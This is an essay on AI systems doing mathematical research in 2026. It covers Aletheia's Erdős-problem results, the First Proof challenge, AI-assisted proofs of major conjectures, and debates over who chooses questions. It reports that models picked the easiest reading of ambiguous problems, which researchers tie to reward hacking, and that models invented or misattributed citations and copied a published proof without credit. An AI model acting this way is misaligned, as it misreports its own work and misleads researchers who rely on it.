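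| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Experts could grade 200 of the candidates that passed Aletheia's verifier. Of these, 68.5 percent were wrong and only 6.5 percent answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. These figures are compatible with a fairly good verifier. If the agent could not have solved any of the 488 problems without a candidate, it failed on 625 problems and withheld its answer on 78 percent of them. The remaining 137 failures still outnumbered the 63 technically correct solutions by more than two to one, because correct solutions were so rare. A filter that works well on exercises can therefore let through mostly errors on open problems.

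The model failed in a different way on the 50 problems it misread. When a statement was ambiguous, it tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even if any expert would have known that Erdős meant something else. A Lean certificate would not have caught these misreadings. Feng and colleagues connect this tendency with reward hacking, which Tao also worried about.

For five of the 13 successes, Aletheia found a published solution, and for another four it worked out a proof that people later found in the literature. The other four were the "autonomous" results that Google announced. Aletheia solved problems 652 and 1051 completely, but answered only one part of 654 and one part of 1040, which each have several parts.

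Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four deserved a research paper by itself. They concluded that many Erdős problems had stayed open because hardly anyone had looked at them. For example, a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem not to have noticed. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. The researchers searched the logs of the agent's reasoning to check that it had not copied the older proofs, but they could not rule out that the model had learned them in training. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism".

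The researchers also gave the 13 problems to Deep Think alone, with the same underlying model, to see how much the agent's design mattered. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computing power per problem as Aletheia. The comparison favors Aletheia, because the researchers chose the problems from its successes. Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed.

### The eigenweights paper and the false citations

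Aletheia's most substantial result without human help concerned a problem from Tony Feng's own research. In 1958 Friedrich Hirzebruch proved that certain numbers describing a complicated curved space are a constant multiple of the corresponding numbers for a simpler companion space. Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang were working on a version of this principle for number theory. In their version, an operation built from derivatives replaces the constant, and the numbers that specify this operation are called eigenweights. They had calculated some eigenweights but did not know a general formula.

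They had included one family of eigenweights, whose values they knew, in an internal test for AI models. Every model failed at first. When a later one succeeded, they preferred its proof to their own and used it in their paper. Feng and colleagues then asked Aletheia for the general case in three prompts, one for each of three families of symmetry groups. It solved all three with methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field that Feng, Yun and Zhang did not know well. Deep Think on its own failed on all three with a similar total amount of computing power.

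The agent produced all the mathematics, but people wrote the final text. Feng and colleagues believe that an author is accountable for everything in a paper, including how it credits earlier work, and that only a person can bear that responsibility.

The model was weak at crediting earlier work. Without web search, it would invent references. In one proof about knots, it cited a theorem from a nonexistent paper, naming two mathematicians as its authors and giving a journal, volume and page numbers. Internet access alone did not fix this. After Google trained the model extensively to use search, it rarely invented papers but still misquoted real ones. In an answer about the divisors of whole numbers, it attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Janos Galambos that contains no such result. These misquotations take longer to catch than invented papers because a reader has to open the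 paper and look for the theorem.

### A scale for autonomy and significance

News reports often confuse how much of a result came from AI with how much it matters to mathematics. Feng and colleagues propose rating the two separately, with levels like those engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate autonomy H if people supplied the core mathematics, C if people and AI both made essential contributions, and A if the AI system supplied essentially all the mathematical content. They rate significance from 0 to 4.

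| Level | Significance | The team's own results in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fit for a contest or a student exercise | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 (A) |
| 1 | New, but too slight for a research paper | Erdős problem 1051 (A) |
| 2 | Publishable in a good journal | Eigenweights (A); bounds on independent sets (C) |
| 3 | Major advance, fit for one of the top five journals | None |
| 4 | Landmark, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

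The independent sets in the table come from a model of gas molecules that repel their neighbors. For a harder version with two kinds of molecule, Aletheia proposed the overall strategy and several key lemmas, and Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo worked out the details. Most mathematicians who work with AI instead devise the strategy themselves and give the AI small technical questions.

The scale would have prevented some misleading headlines, because a result can be rated A0, meaning that a machine did all the work and the mathematics is trivial. But level 2 covers nearly everything mathematicians publish. The team made it that wide on purpose, to avoid disputes about how to rank people's work. The autonomy letter also doesn't reflect who posed the question. The eigenweights result counts as an A, although Feng and his colleagues had arrived at the problem themselves and knew that the answer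 would be useful. This omission matters a good deal for the reported consensus, which leaves the choice of questions to people.

The two empty rows soon had entries. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which belongs in the last row.

### First Proof

Because the Erdős problems are public, nobody can be sure that a model has not already met a solution. Eleven mathematicians, among them Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who joined Luong and Brown on a panel at the symposium, devised the First Proof challenge to avoid this difficulty. As Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof*, they had a proof of about five pages or less for each of the ten questions and had never put it online. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the answers on 13 February. In their own trials, the best public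 models had struggled with many of the questions when they got a single attempt. (The name comes from baking, where the first proof is the stage when the whole batch of dough rises before the baker divides it.)

Google ran two versions of Aletheia, here called A and B, on different underlying models. In Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, the experts whom the team consulted reached these verdicts:

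| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

Google reported this as six out of ten, counting the better of the two versions' attempts at each question. The team acknowledges that it drew on its own expertise to choose between them. Separately, A solved four questions, and B solved five if one accepts its disputed answer to question 8. "Correct" meant publishable after minor revisions. The experts agreed about the mathematics in question 8 and found no errors, but they disagreed over whether a sketchy passage about smoothing the edges of a surface needed only minor revision.

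The failure on question 7 shows how plausible a wrong proof can be. Version A relied on the Euler characteristic, a number found by cutting a shape into pieces and counting corners minus edges plus faces, and so on in higher dimensions. Suppose a shape has a symmetry that leaves no piece in place and returns everything to its starting position when applied twice. The symmetry then pairs off the corners, the edges and the faces, so every count is even and so is the Euler characteristic. But this argument needs a finite number of pieces to count, and the space in question 7 has infinitely many. Version B found a correct proof, using about ten times as much computation as anything the team had seen before. The question had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book by Shmuel Weinberger, one of the eleven organizers.

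OpenAI also tried the ten questions and believed at least five of its attempts, on questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were probably correct. It first counted question 2 as well but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary. Its researchers interacted with the models by hand, so the result is not directly comparable with Google's. If both companies' counts are correct, their systems together solved eight of the ten questions, all except 1 and 3.

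Both companies had arranged their own tests. For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the tests themselves and had at least two expert referees grade each answer without knowing which system had written it. They admitted only systems built on publicly available models and tested four, which did not include Aletheia. The systems solved seven problems in June. One was about stochastic differential equations, and the successful argument differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. None of the systems made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

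The referees also found familiar faults in the AI solutions, which often spelled out the routine steps in great detail but hurried over the hardest one, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Three systems solved a problem about folding paper into a Möbius band by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Several solutions borrowed his wording and even his point labels without citing the paper. The organizers wrote that they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

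*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores for a third batch of problems, released in October. ProofCouncil, an agent from an academic team, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Three other systems solved four, three and none. Each batch had different problems and somewhat different rules, so the rise from Google's six to ProofCouncil's nine is only a rough measure of progress. But the October systems had one attempt and a 24-hour limit, and outside referees graded them, so ProofCouncil's score is more trustworthy than Google's.

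Even a perfect score would leave much of the reported consensus untested. The organizers write that choosing questions and forming new definitions are at least as important as proving things, and in June they had no concrete proposal for measuring how well an AI system does either.

### Bubeck and problem 1196

Bubeck's talk covered what OpenAI's models had done in probability, combinatorics and optimization between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a span of less than a year. Shortly before the meeting, he had argued on OpenAI's podcast that progress was rapid. According to The Decoder, he said that 80 percent of the mathematicians in the room at a conference 18 months earlier had thought larger language models could never solve open research problems. That was the opinion of one audience, but it had plainly become untenable by May 2026.

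Liam Price's solution of Erdős problem 1196, from the period of the talk, is a good example of what Bubeck meant by outsourced thinking. Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). After finding the proof, the model took another 30 minutes to write it up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

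The digested form of the proof is based on random chains of divisors whose probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function Λ. Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and zero otherwise. Its values for all divisors q of n add up to log n, so if the chain steps from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, the probabilities add up to one.

It remains to see how often such a chain visits a given number a. Suppose that it visits each larger number n with probability 1/(n log n). It can reach a only from a multiple aq, so the probability that it visits a is

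Σ 1/(aq log(aq)) × Λ(q)/log(aq) = (1/a) Σ Λ(q)/(q(log a + log q)²),

where the sum runs over all q above 1. Mertens's theorem says that the values of Λ(q)/q for q up to x add up to log x, apart from a bounded error. One can therefore replace the last sum by the integral of 1/(log a + t)² over all positive t, which is exactly 1/log a. The probability of visiting a comes out at about 1/(a log a), the same pattern as for the larger numbers, and this is also the amount that a adds to Erdős's score. A chain can visit at most one member of a primitive set, so the scores of a set of large numbers add up to at most about one. A full proof has to control the errors, which become negligible as the numbers grow.

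A specialist would find very little of this difficult. Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Tao saw in it a previously undescribed link between how whole numbers factor and the theory of Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on their current state. Kevin Barreto, who was about to join OpenAI, called using such a process a creative step that people had overlooked for years.

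Price supplied neither the idea nor the argument, so in this case a person really did outsource the thinking. The understanding came afterwards, from experts who read the result and worked out what it meant. That fits Bubeck's remark at Stanford that "you have to do the understanding for yourself". (Whether mathematicians need to understand every proof they use is a separate question.)

The case is less useful as a measure of ability because it is one success, and nobody has published how many similar prompts failed. OpenAI didn't provide anything closer to a failure rate until October, when it released results on 372 families of problems after trying about 4,000. About half of the manuscripts it released had not been verified when they appeared.

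### Long searches, self-reflection and better algorithms

Sergei Gukov spoke about tasks with a long horizon and sparse rewards, in which a system must make many moves before getting feedback on whether any were good. Searching for a proof is often like this. If each step offers ten choices and only one sequence of 20 steps leads to a proof, random guessing will succeed about once in 10²⁰ tries, and the failed tries don't show which steps were right. In a lecture two months earlier, *The role of AI in mathematical (re)search*, Gukov (2026) described research as a search and said that AI still had trouble with long chains of reasoning and with problems far from its training data. He considered this good news because it left meaningful research to do. The symposium's program listed Gukov only under Caltech, but he is also a co-author of both papers on Aletheia.

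Aletheia's verifier is one way to make rewards less sparse. The generator receives feedback on flaws as soon as it finishes a draft, well before any mathematician reads it. The Erdős run shows the limit of this approach, since the search ends when the verifier accepts a proof, even if the proof is wrong.

Sanjeev Arora's talk was called "Rethinking thoughts: Power of self-reflection for AI (and humans)". The summary of his earlier lecture, *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, questioned the belief that human-made training data must limit what AI can do, and pointed to models that improve by generating new data. *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, a talk announcement from Arora's university, Princeton, describes "cognitive wells", in which a model's reasoning gets stuck although a better line exists elsewhere. A Princeton system that sometimes escapes them did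 very well on the Olympiad-style benchmark that Google used for Aletheia, at $20 to $30 per problem. The idea resembles Google's suggestion that a model's own long reasoning can mislead it, and it suggests the same remedy, which is to have the model look at its work afresh.

Brown based his optimism on "algorithmic progress", by which he meant learning to "do much more with the same amount of data and compute". Google's figures from the preceding months partly support him. The January 2026 version of Deep Think matched the July 2025 version's score on the Olympiad-style problems with about a hundredth of the computing power. When only the computing power was increased, scores on the PhD-level exercises levelled off far below those on the Olympiad problems, and Feng and colleagues concluded that they would have to change the method.

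The hundredfold reduction applies only to the computing power a model uses while answering. Google also trained the January model further and did not publish how much computing power that took, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from additional training.

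## Who chooses the questions?

Researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly presented answers to questions that people had given their systems. The rough consensus was that people will continue to choose the questions and form the concepts that mathematics needs. Since the symposium, AI has solved problems that are much more famous, so there is now better evidence for testing both claims.

### Four cases since May

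OpenAI released ten results together on 1 August, and they count as one case here.

| Result | Who posed it | Who picked it for the AI | Guidance | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (20 May) | Erdős, 1946 | OpenAI, while evaluating a model | Apparently none | A new use of existing theory |
| Ten results (1 August) | Many people, including Erdős | OpenAI, which does not explain how | OpenAI credits the model with the arguments | Unclear |
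| Riemann hypothesis (20 November) | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Alpöge chose the approach | Too early to tell |
| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture (2 December) | Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra, 1984 | Presumably Google's team | A push toward the exact answer | An AI's trick, which a person made general |

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. If adjacent grid points are one unit apart, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances one, so n points form nearly 6n pairs. In larger grids, a point can have more than 12 others at the same distance, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better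 than a grid, and most mathematicians believed him.

An internal OpenAI model found one that does. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used tools from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers, in a way nobody had managed for this problem. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt calls it the first result an AI produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Litt had judged most of the First Proof attempts in February bogus, so his opinion carries some weight. But the theory behind the proof already existed, and the model connected two subjects that people had developed.

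People then chose what to do next. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures, which concerns the sums and products one can form from a set of numbers. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 different sums of two members but 42 different products. The first ten powers of two give 19 products but 55 sums. Erdős and others expected that a set could never keep both counts low. Bloom's group found sets of real numbers for which both grow more slowly than the conjecture allows. (The version for whole numbers is still open.)

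The ten August results range from coding theory to quantum complexity. One concerns a group of people in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colors. With two colors, any group of six must contain a triangle of a single color, and with three colors, any group of 17 must. Erdős asked how fast the required group size grows as k increases, and the model proved that it outgrows every exponential function. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the computing needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000, based on the company's prices for its model Sol. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and OpenAI states that the arguments came from the model.

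OpenAI calls the ten a "selection" and says it tests models on open problems during development, but it does not describe how it picks them. This also makes it hard to judge how much people guided the models. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat Tao's complaint that companies have not published the prompts behind most such results, so human insight may have steered the search to an unknown degree. They still regard the unit distance result and two of the August ones as a watershed, because many mathematicians had worked on those problems and published partial results.

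### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is easier to trace. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish broadcaster that his dream was to solve it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

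Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines who contributed what. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation. One builds a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 1)³ has at x = 1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions. If each of N solutions counts m times, then N is at most d/m, so more repetition gives a tighter limit. One checks the repetition by taking derivatives, which works for polynomials but not for whole numbers.

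Alpöge says that the new proof replaces the derivatives with a series of transformations, and that Claude calculated how many were needed. Claude then went beyond the mathematics Alpöge knew well. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". That fits Alpöge's account, in which he picked the problem and the line of attack, and Claude did most of what followed.

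Many mathematicians had thought that proving the hypothesis would require new concepts, so the more interesting question is whether Claude also formed some. In March, Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A new connection would be impressive but similar to the unit distance result, whereas a new type of mathematics would be direct evidence against the claim that people form the concepts.

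Mathematicians call this second kind of work theory building. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* illustrates it with negative numbers, since a calculator could not subtract three from two until somebody thought of numbers below zero. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, mostly combined familiar ideas in a new way. At first glance he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also of Oxford, thinks it is too early to separate deep new theory from existing techniques. Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff and Claude cut the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000 in the week after the announcement, which should make the search for new ideas easier.

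### The Cohen–Lenstra case

Google's December result shows more clearly how a concept came about. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If one adds √−5 to the whole numbers, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of the four factors breaks down further. Each such system has a finite group, the class group, that measures the failure.

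Cohen and Lenstra predicted statistics for these groups. One prediction concerns imaginary quadratic fields, the systems built from the square root of a negative number. On average, the class group of such a field should have exactly 2 elements x for which 5x = 0, meaning that five copies of x combine to the neutral element. The neutral element always satisfies this equation, so there should be an average of one other solution per field.

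Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the matching statement for 3 in 1971. For 5, mathematicians couldn't even show that the average stays bounded. The best result, by Kannan Soundararajan in 2000, allowed it to grow roughly like the fourth root of the size of the fields. Cogentic, a Google system that coordinates many AI agents, first reduced the possible growth to a power of the logarithm. It then proved that the average is bounded, and finally that it is 2.

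The central trick takes only a few lines of algebra. If 5x = 0 and y = 2x, then 2y = 4x = −x. Conversely, if 2x = y and 2y = −x, then 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. The one condition on five copies of x is therefore equivalent to two conditions with three terms each, x + x − y = 0 and y + y + x = 0. This helps because mathematicians already had a good geometric way to handle three-term conditions from their work on the prime 3. The agents still had to count the solutions, and they used ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave on average over time, to show that the errors cancel.

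The only outside mathematician on the project was Carlo Pagano of Concordia University in Canada, a visiting researcher at DeepMind. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says the system worked under Pagano's guidance throughout. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the paper's section about the collaboration, has a different emphasis. It says the team urged Cogentic to pursue the exact value after Cogentic had shown that the average is bounded, but Pagano extracted the central idea only after the proof was complete. The two accounts are compatible if the guidance concerned the goal and left the method to the agents.

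Pagano then turned the trick into a method for every odd prime. For 7, it might use the conditions 2x = y, 2y = z and 2z = x, which together give 8x = x, so 7x = 0. Again, no condition has more than three terms. He gave the general method back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of Davenport and Heilbronn's theorem and to show that the size of the class group is divisible by three for a positive share of quadratic fields. Aletheia 2, the successor to the agent that Luong had presented at Stanford, used the same idea to improve the best bound for 7.

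The agents found the trick of naming 2x and treating it as a second unknown, and Pagano saw that it was an instance of a general method. Jordan Ellenberg did something similar when he noticed the hidden cube in AlphaEvolve's output. These cases partly support the claim that people form the concepts. But the agents' trick was itself a small conceptual step, and no one knows whether they would have found the general method if Pagano hadn't found it first.

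### Solving problems that other people chose

In each of these cases, AI solved a problem that people had posed long before. Because people chose to use AI this way, the cases don't show that it could not have chosen a good problem itself.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, is a useful comparison. As a graduate student at Princeton, he begged his adviser, Peter Sarnak, for a problem to work on. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, Sarnak gave him one in the area he had liked least as an undergraduate, and later a steady supply of others. Tsimerman solved the first one and went on to set his own research program. His first paper alone would have given no evidence either way about his ability to choose problems.

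Companies also have good reasons to use problems that people already care about, because everyone recognizes the value of solving a famous conjecture, while the answer to a question nobody has asked needs a long explanation. Convenience matters too. In May a Google DeepMind team tried its agent on 353 Erdős problems and solved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these 353 were the ones volunteers had already written in Lean, and that nobody had picked them for their interest. Sometimes another mathematician suggests the problem. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting the Jacobian conjecture to him.

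There is some evidence that AI systems choose questions on a smaller scale. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a certain line. Claude failed, but along the way it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent without being asked to. But specialists had been improving the percentage for decades, so Claude moved from one established question to another and did not pose a new one.

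Cogentic also makes choices, since its coordinating program splits a problem into several directions for different agents to explore. Yet its designers forbid the coordinator to have mathematical opinions. It may not guess the answer or favor a route, and its job is to allocate effort and look for gaps. If Cogentic shows little taste at the top level, that is partly because Google built it that way. In November, the same system improved a 1992 guarantee on how fast a computer can factor large numbers. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), people built the system and gave it an opening command, and it received no human input after that. The opening command may be a very small share of the labor, but it is where the question came from. (Feng and his colleagues had likewise arrived at the eigenweights problem before Aletheia solved it.)

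### Whether AI could choose well

Like the claim about understanding proofs, the claim that choosing questions will "remain human" can be a forecast that AI will not choose well or a value judgment. Evidence can settle only the forecast. Researchers would have to compare a model's choices with those of mathematicians, because solving more famous problems would not show that a model can choose good ones.

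Bloom's work suggests one way to test how well a model chooses problems. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom used 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty, requiring that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. The benchmark measures how well models solve these problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and four other systems scored zero, with a budget of $300 per problem. But one could also ask a model to choose its own 68 from the 652 and count how many match Bloom's. A random list would share about seven.

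Even another expert could not be expected to match Bloom's selection exactly, which he calls "very personal and subjective". Seven of his problems concern Sidon sets, such as {1, 2, 5, 7}, in which no two pairs of members have the same sum. Both he and Erdős were fond of them. Erdős's prizes are a rough record of his own judgment, since he offered more for problems he thought harder or more important, but Bloom's list includes many problems with no prize and leaves out some with large ones. The natural standard for a model is therefore how often a second specialist agrees with Bloom. If the model agreed with him about as often, it would be hard to argue that it lacked a mathematician's judgment about open problems.

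Such a test has weaknesses. Bloom's list is public, so a newer model may have been trained on it, and researchers would need unpublished lists. A model could also do well just by recognizing famous problems, since the literature discusses them most. Researchers could run the same test on Freedman's formulas for taste and interest, and it would be informative if a ratio did as well as a language model.

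Picking from a list is also easier than posing something new. To test whether models can pose good questions, researchers could ask models and mathematicians to write questions in the same field, hide who wrote which, and have specialists mark the ones they would spend a month on. A stronger test would be to count the later work that builds on each question. OpenAI could cite five papers that built on the unit distance result within ten weeks. This test would be slow, and researchers would have to keep the authorship hidden for some time, because a question from a well-known laboratory might attract attention for its source alone.

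Concepts are the hardest to test because the models have read about nearly every concept people use. One option is to train a model only on papers written before a certain year and see whether it proposes definitions that mathematicians adopted later. The older literature is small, though, so a weak result might only mean that the model had too little to learn from. Another option is to let agents add definitions to a library like mathlib and see whether mathematicians choose to use them. If mathematicians repeatedly used them without first having to repair the definitions or find the general idea themselves, the claim that AI cannot form concepts would be false. That claim would look much stronger than it does now if serious attempts kept failing while models went on proving harder theorems.

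### Tsimerman's forecast

Tsimerman does not expect people to keep their lead for long. In July he said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians now do. He told Quanta Magazine that it would surpass mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had just announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, so he has a tie to the industry. But he has also stopped taking graduate students because he fears preparing them for a career that may not exist, which suggests that he believes his forecast and isn't only promoting AI.

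He argues that people keep naming a limit and AI keeps passing it. They expected that a program that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that one that could win contests would never do research. Now they say the limit is theory building. Events since July have supported his argument. In October, Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, and it was proved a month later. Experienced forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium Prize problem (one of seven set by the Clay Mathematics Institute, each worth a million dollars) would be solved by the end of 2026.

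Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won the Fields Medal at the same congress, expects a different division of labor, in which mathematicians come up with the theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details. As AI improves, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Ellenberg made much the same prediction in a 2014 book, writing that mathematicians would reclassify whatever machines took over as "computation". This fairly describes what happened with multiplication and algebra, as people stopped counting such work as research and found harder things to do.

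However, the reply is not enough to defend the rough consensus. If mathematicians reclassify each job once a machine can do it, the hardest part of mathematics will remain human by definition, however little is left. Deng also needs to show that people will always do some of it better than machines, and past experience with calculators doesn't establish that, because calculators never produced strategies.

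Tsimerman's argument also has a weakness. Each limit that AI has passed so far involved tasks whose answers someone could check fairly quickly, and Lean has made checking quicker still. A new question or definition has no such check. Tao made this point about digestion, where the value of the work may take years to appear, and it applies at least as much here. But the mathematical literature is a vast record of which questions people pursued and which definitions they kept, and learning from all of it may be enough to teach models taste. The trend is therefore strong evidence that AI will outdo people at proving things, but only moderate evidence that it will soon choose questions and define concepts as well as they do. Pagano's experience with the agents makes it less likely that AI will lag far behind in these skills for long.

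### Whether people should choose

Even if Tsimerman turns out to be right, several of the mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed in Philadelphia would deny that mathematics had been "solved". They argued that solving open problems is only one of the things people want from mathematics. AI may change which of these aims are worth pursuing, but not why a person might want to do mathematics.

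The best argument for this view is that whether a question is worth a year's work depends on people's interests, even though the truth of the answer does not. An engineer may want a method that works, a number theorist may want to know why the primes behave as they do, and a hobbyist may want an enjoyable evening. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and is one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, told Quanta Magazine that current AI is clearly better at mathematics than he is. He continues because he likes thinking about numbers, and more skilled AI would not make that a mistake, just as someone who enjoys playing the piano would not hire a machine to play it.

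But an adviser can often serve a person's purposes better than the person could alone. A reader who asks a good librarian for a novel may get a better book, by her own taste, than she would have found herself. Mathematicians could likewise decide what they want to understand and let an AI system suggest questions that would help them understand it, as Sarnak did for Tsimerman. The argument from purposes therefore supports leaving people the final decision about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't require them to pick each problem.

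Some of what makes a question important is also less personal than the argument suggests. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis is true. A program that only counted such theorems would have ranked the hypothesis near the top, without having any purpose of its own. The program would have relied on literature written by people, as any young mathematician does.

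The claim that people should choose the questions also leaves open which people. Tsimerman used to work on what he called "cool little things", but in the two years before he won the Fields Medal, he gave these up for projects that he thought would impress the people who award prizes. Companies also have an audience to impress, and according to Quanta Magazine, Erdős's problems have become a series of publicity successes for some of the world's largest technology companies. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen of the problems, no longer tries because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. The companies' work on the problems changed which questions he wanted to pursue, even though he was still free to choose them.

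People can also stop choosing questions even if nobody has shown that AI chooses them well. On 26 November an 18-year-old engineering student in France opened a website called Left to Solve, which collects tens of thousands of open problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that a visitor connects an AI agent, which can pick a problem, work on it and submit a proof in Lean. By the following Monday the site reported 2,616 solutions. Many were to questions from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and some proofs answered a question that somebody had mistranslated into Lean. Attempts now take so little effort that an agent can work through a long list without anyone first deciding that a particular question deserves an answer.

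## Does a person have to understand the proof?

Left to Solve can accept thousands of proofs over a weekend because Lean checks them, so nobody has to read them. The rough consensus was that understanding why a proof works remains a human task. A proof that nobody understands raises three separate questions: whether mathematicians can trust the result, whether they can use it, and whether it counts as a success for mathematics. The speakers mostly agreed about trust, said little about use, and disagreed about success.

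### Trust without understanding

Tao, de Moura, Buzzard and Freedman all accept that a person can believe a theorem without following its proof, as long as Lean has checked the proof and somebody has checked the formal statement. That person must understand the statement, but not the proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. Levent Alpöge told the Hindustan Times that he published no ordinary proof because a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on interviews in the Guardian, puts the 17 million lines of Lean at about 250,000 pages. Someone who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish. Mathematicians still have better grounds for believing this theorem than many whose proofs specialists have read, because Lean checks every step and a tired referee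 can miss a false one.

A week later, Anthropic produced a shortened version that would fill about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page, which a determined specialist could read. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and a proof that is too long to read when it appears may later be made short enough.

### Use without understanding

People often need only a theorem's statement to use it. Group theorists have cited the classification of finite simple groups for decades, although very few of them have read its proof. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a result OpenAI released in October, can be used in the same way. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *New Math from OpenAI*, it lets a computer find square roots modulo a prime quickly without making random choices.

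A standard method for this needs a number that is not itself a square modulo the prime. For the prime 7, every square leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 on division by 7, so 3 works. About half of all remainders qualify, and programs usually pick one at random. The new theorem guarantees that a program trying 2, 3, 4 and so on will soon reach one that works. A programmer can rely on that guarantee without knowing anything about the proof.

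Someone who wants to reuse a proof's method has to understand the proof. The group that worked through the proof of Erdős problem 1196 settled further conjectures with the same random chains, which they could not have learned from the theorem's statement alone.

### Where the speakers disagreed

Tao doesn't want authors to publish a verified proof that nobody has digested, whereas Freedman looked forward to such proofs. Bubeck's remark that people have to do the understanding for themselves sounds close to Tao's view, but it is compatible with Freedman's because it doesn't imply that someone should understand every proof.

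Buzzard wants different things from different proofs. Lean code was enough for him to judge a claimed counterexample, but in his Fermat project he cares about the theory behind the theorem. He was not satisfied with how AI companies released their results in the autumn. According to the Hindustan Times, he said at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October that they were doing only one part of the job.

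### The 722 manuscripts of 6 October

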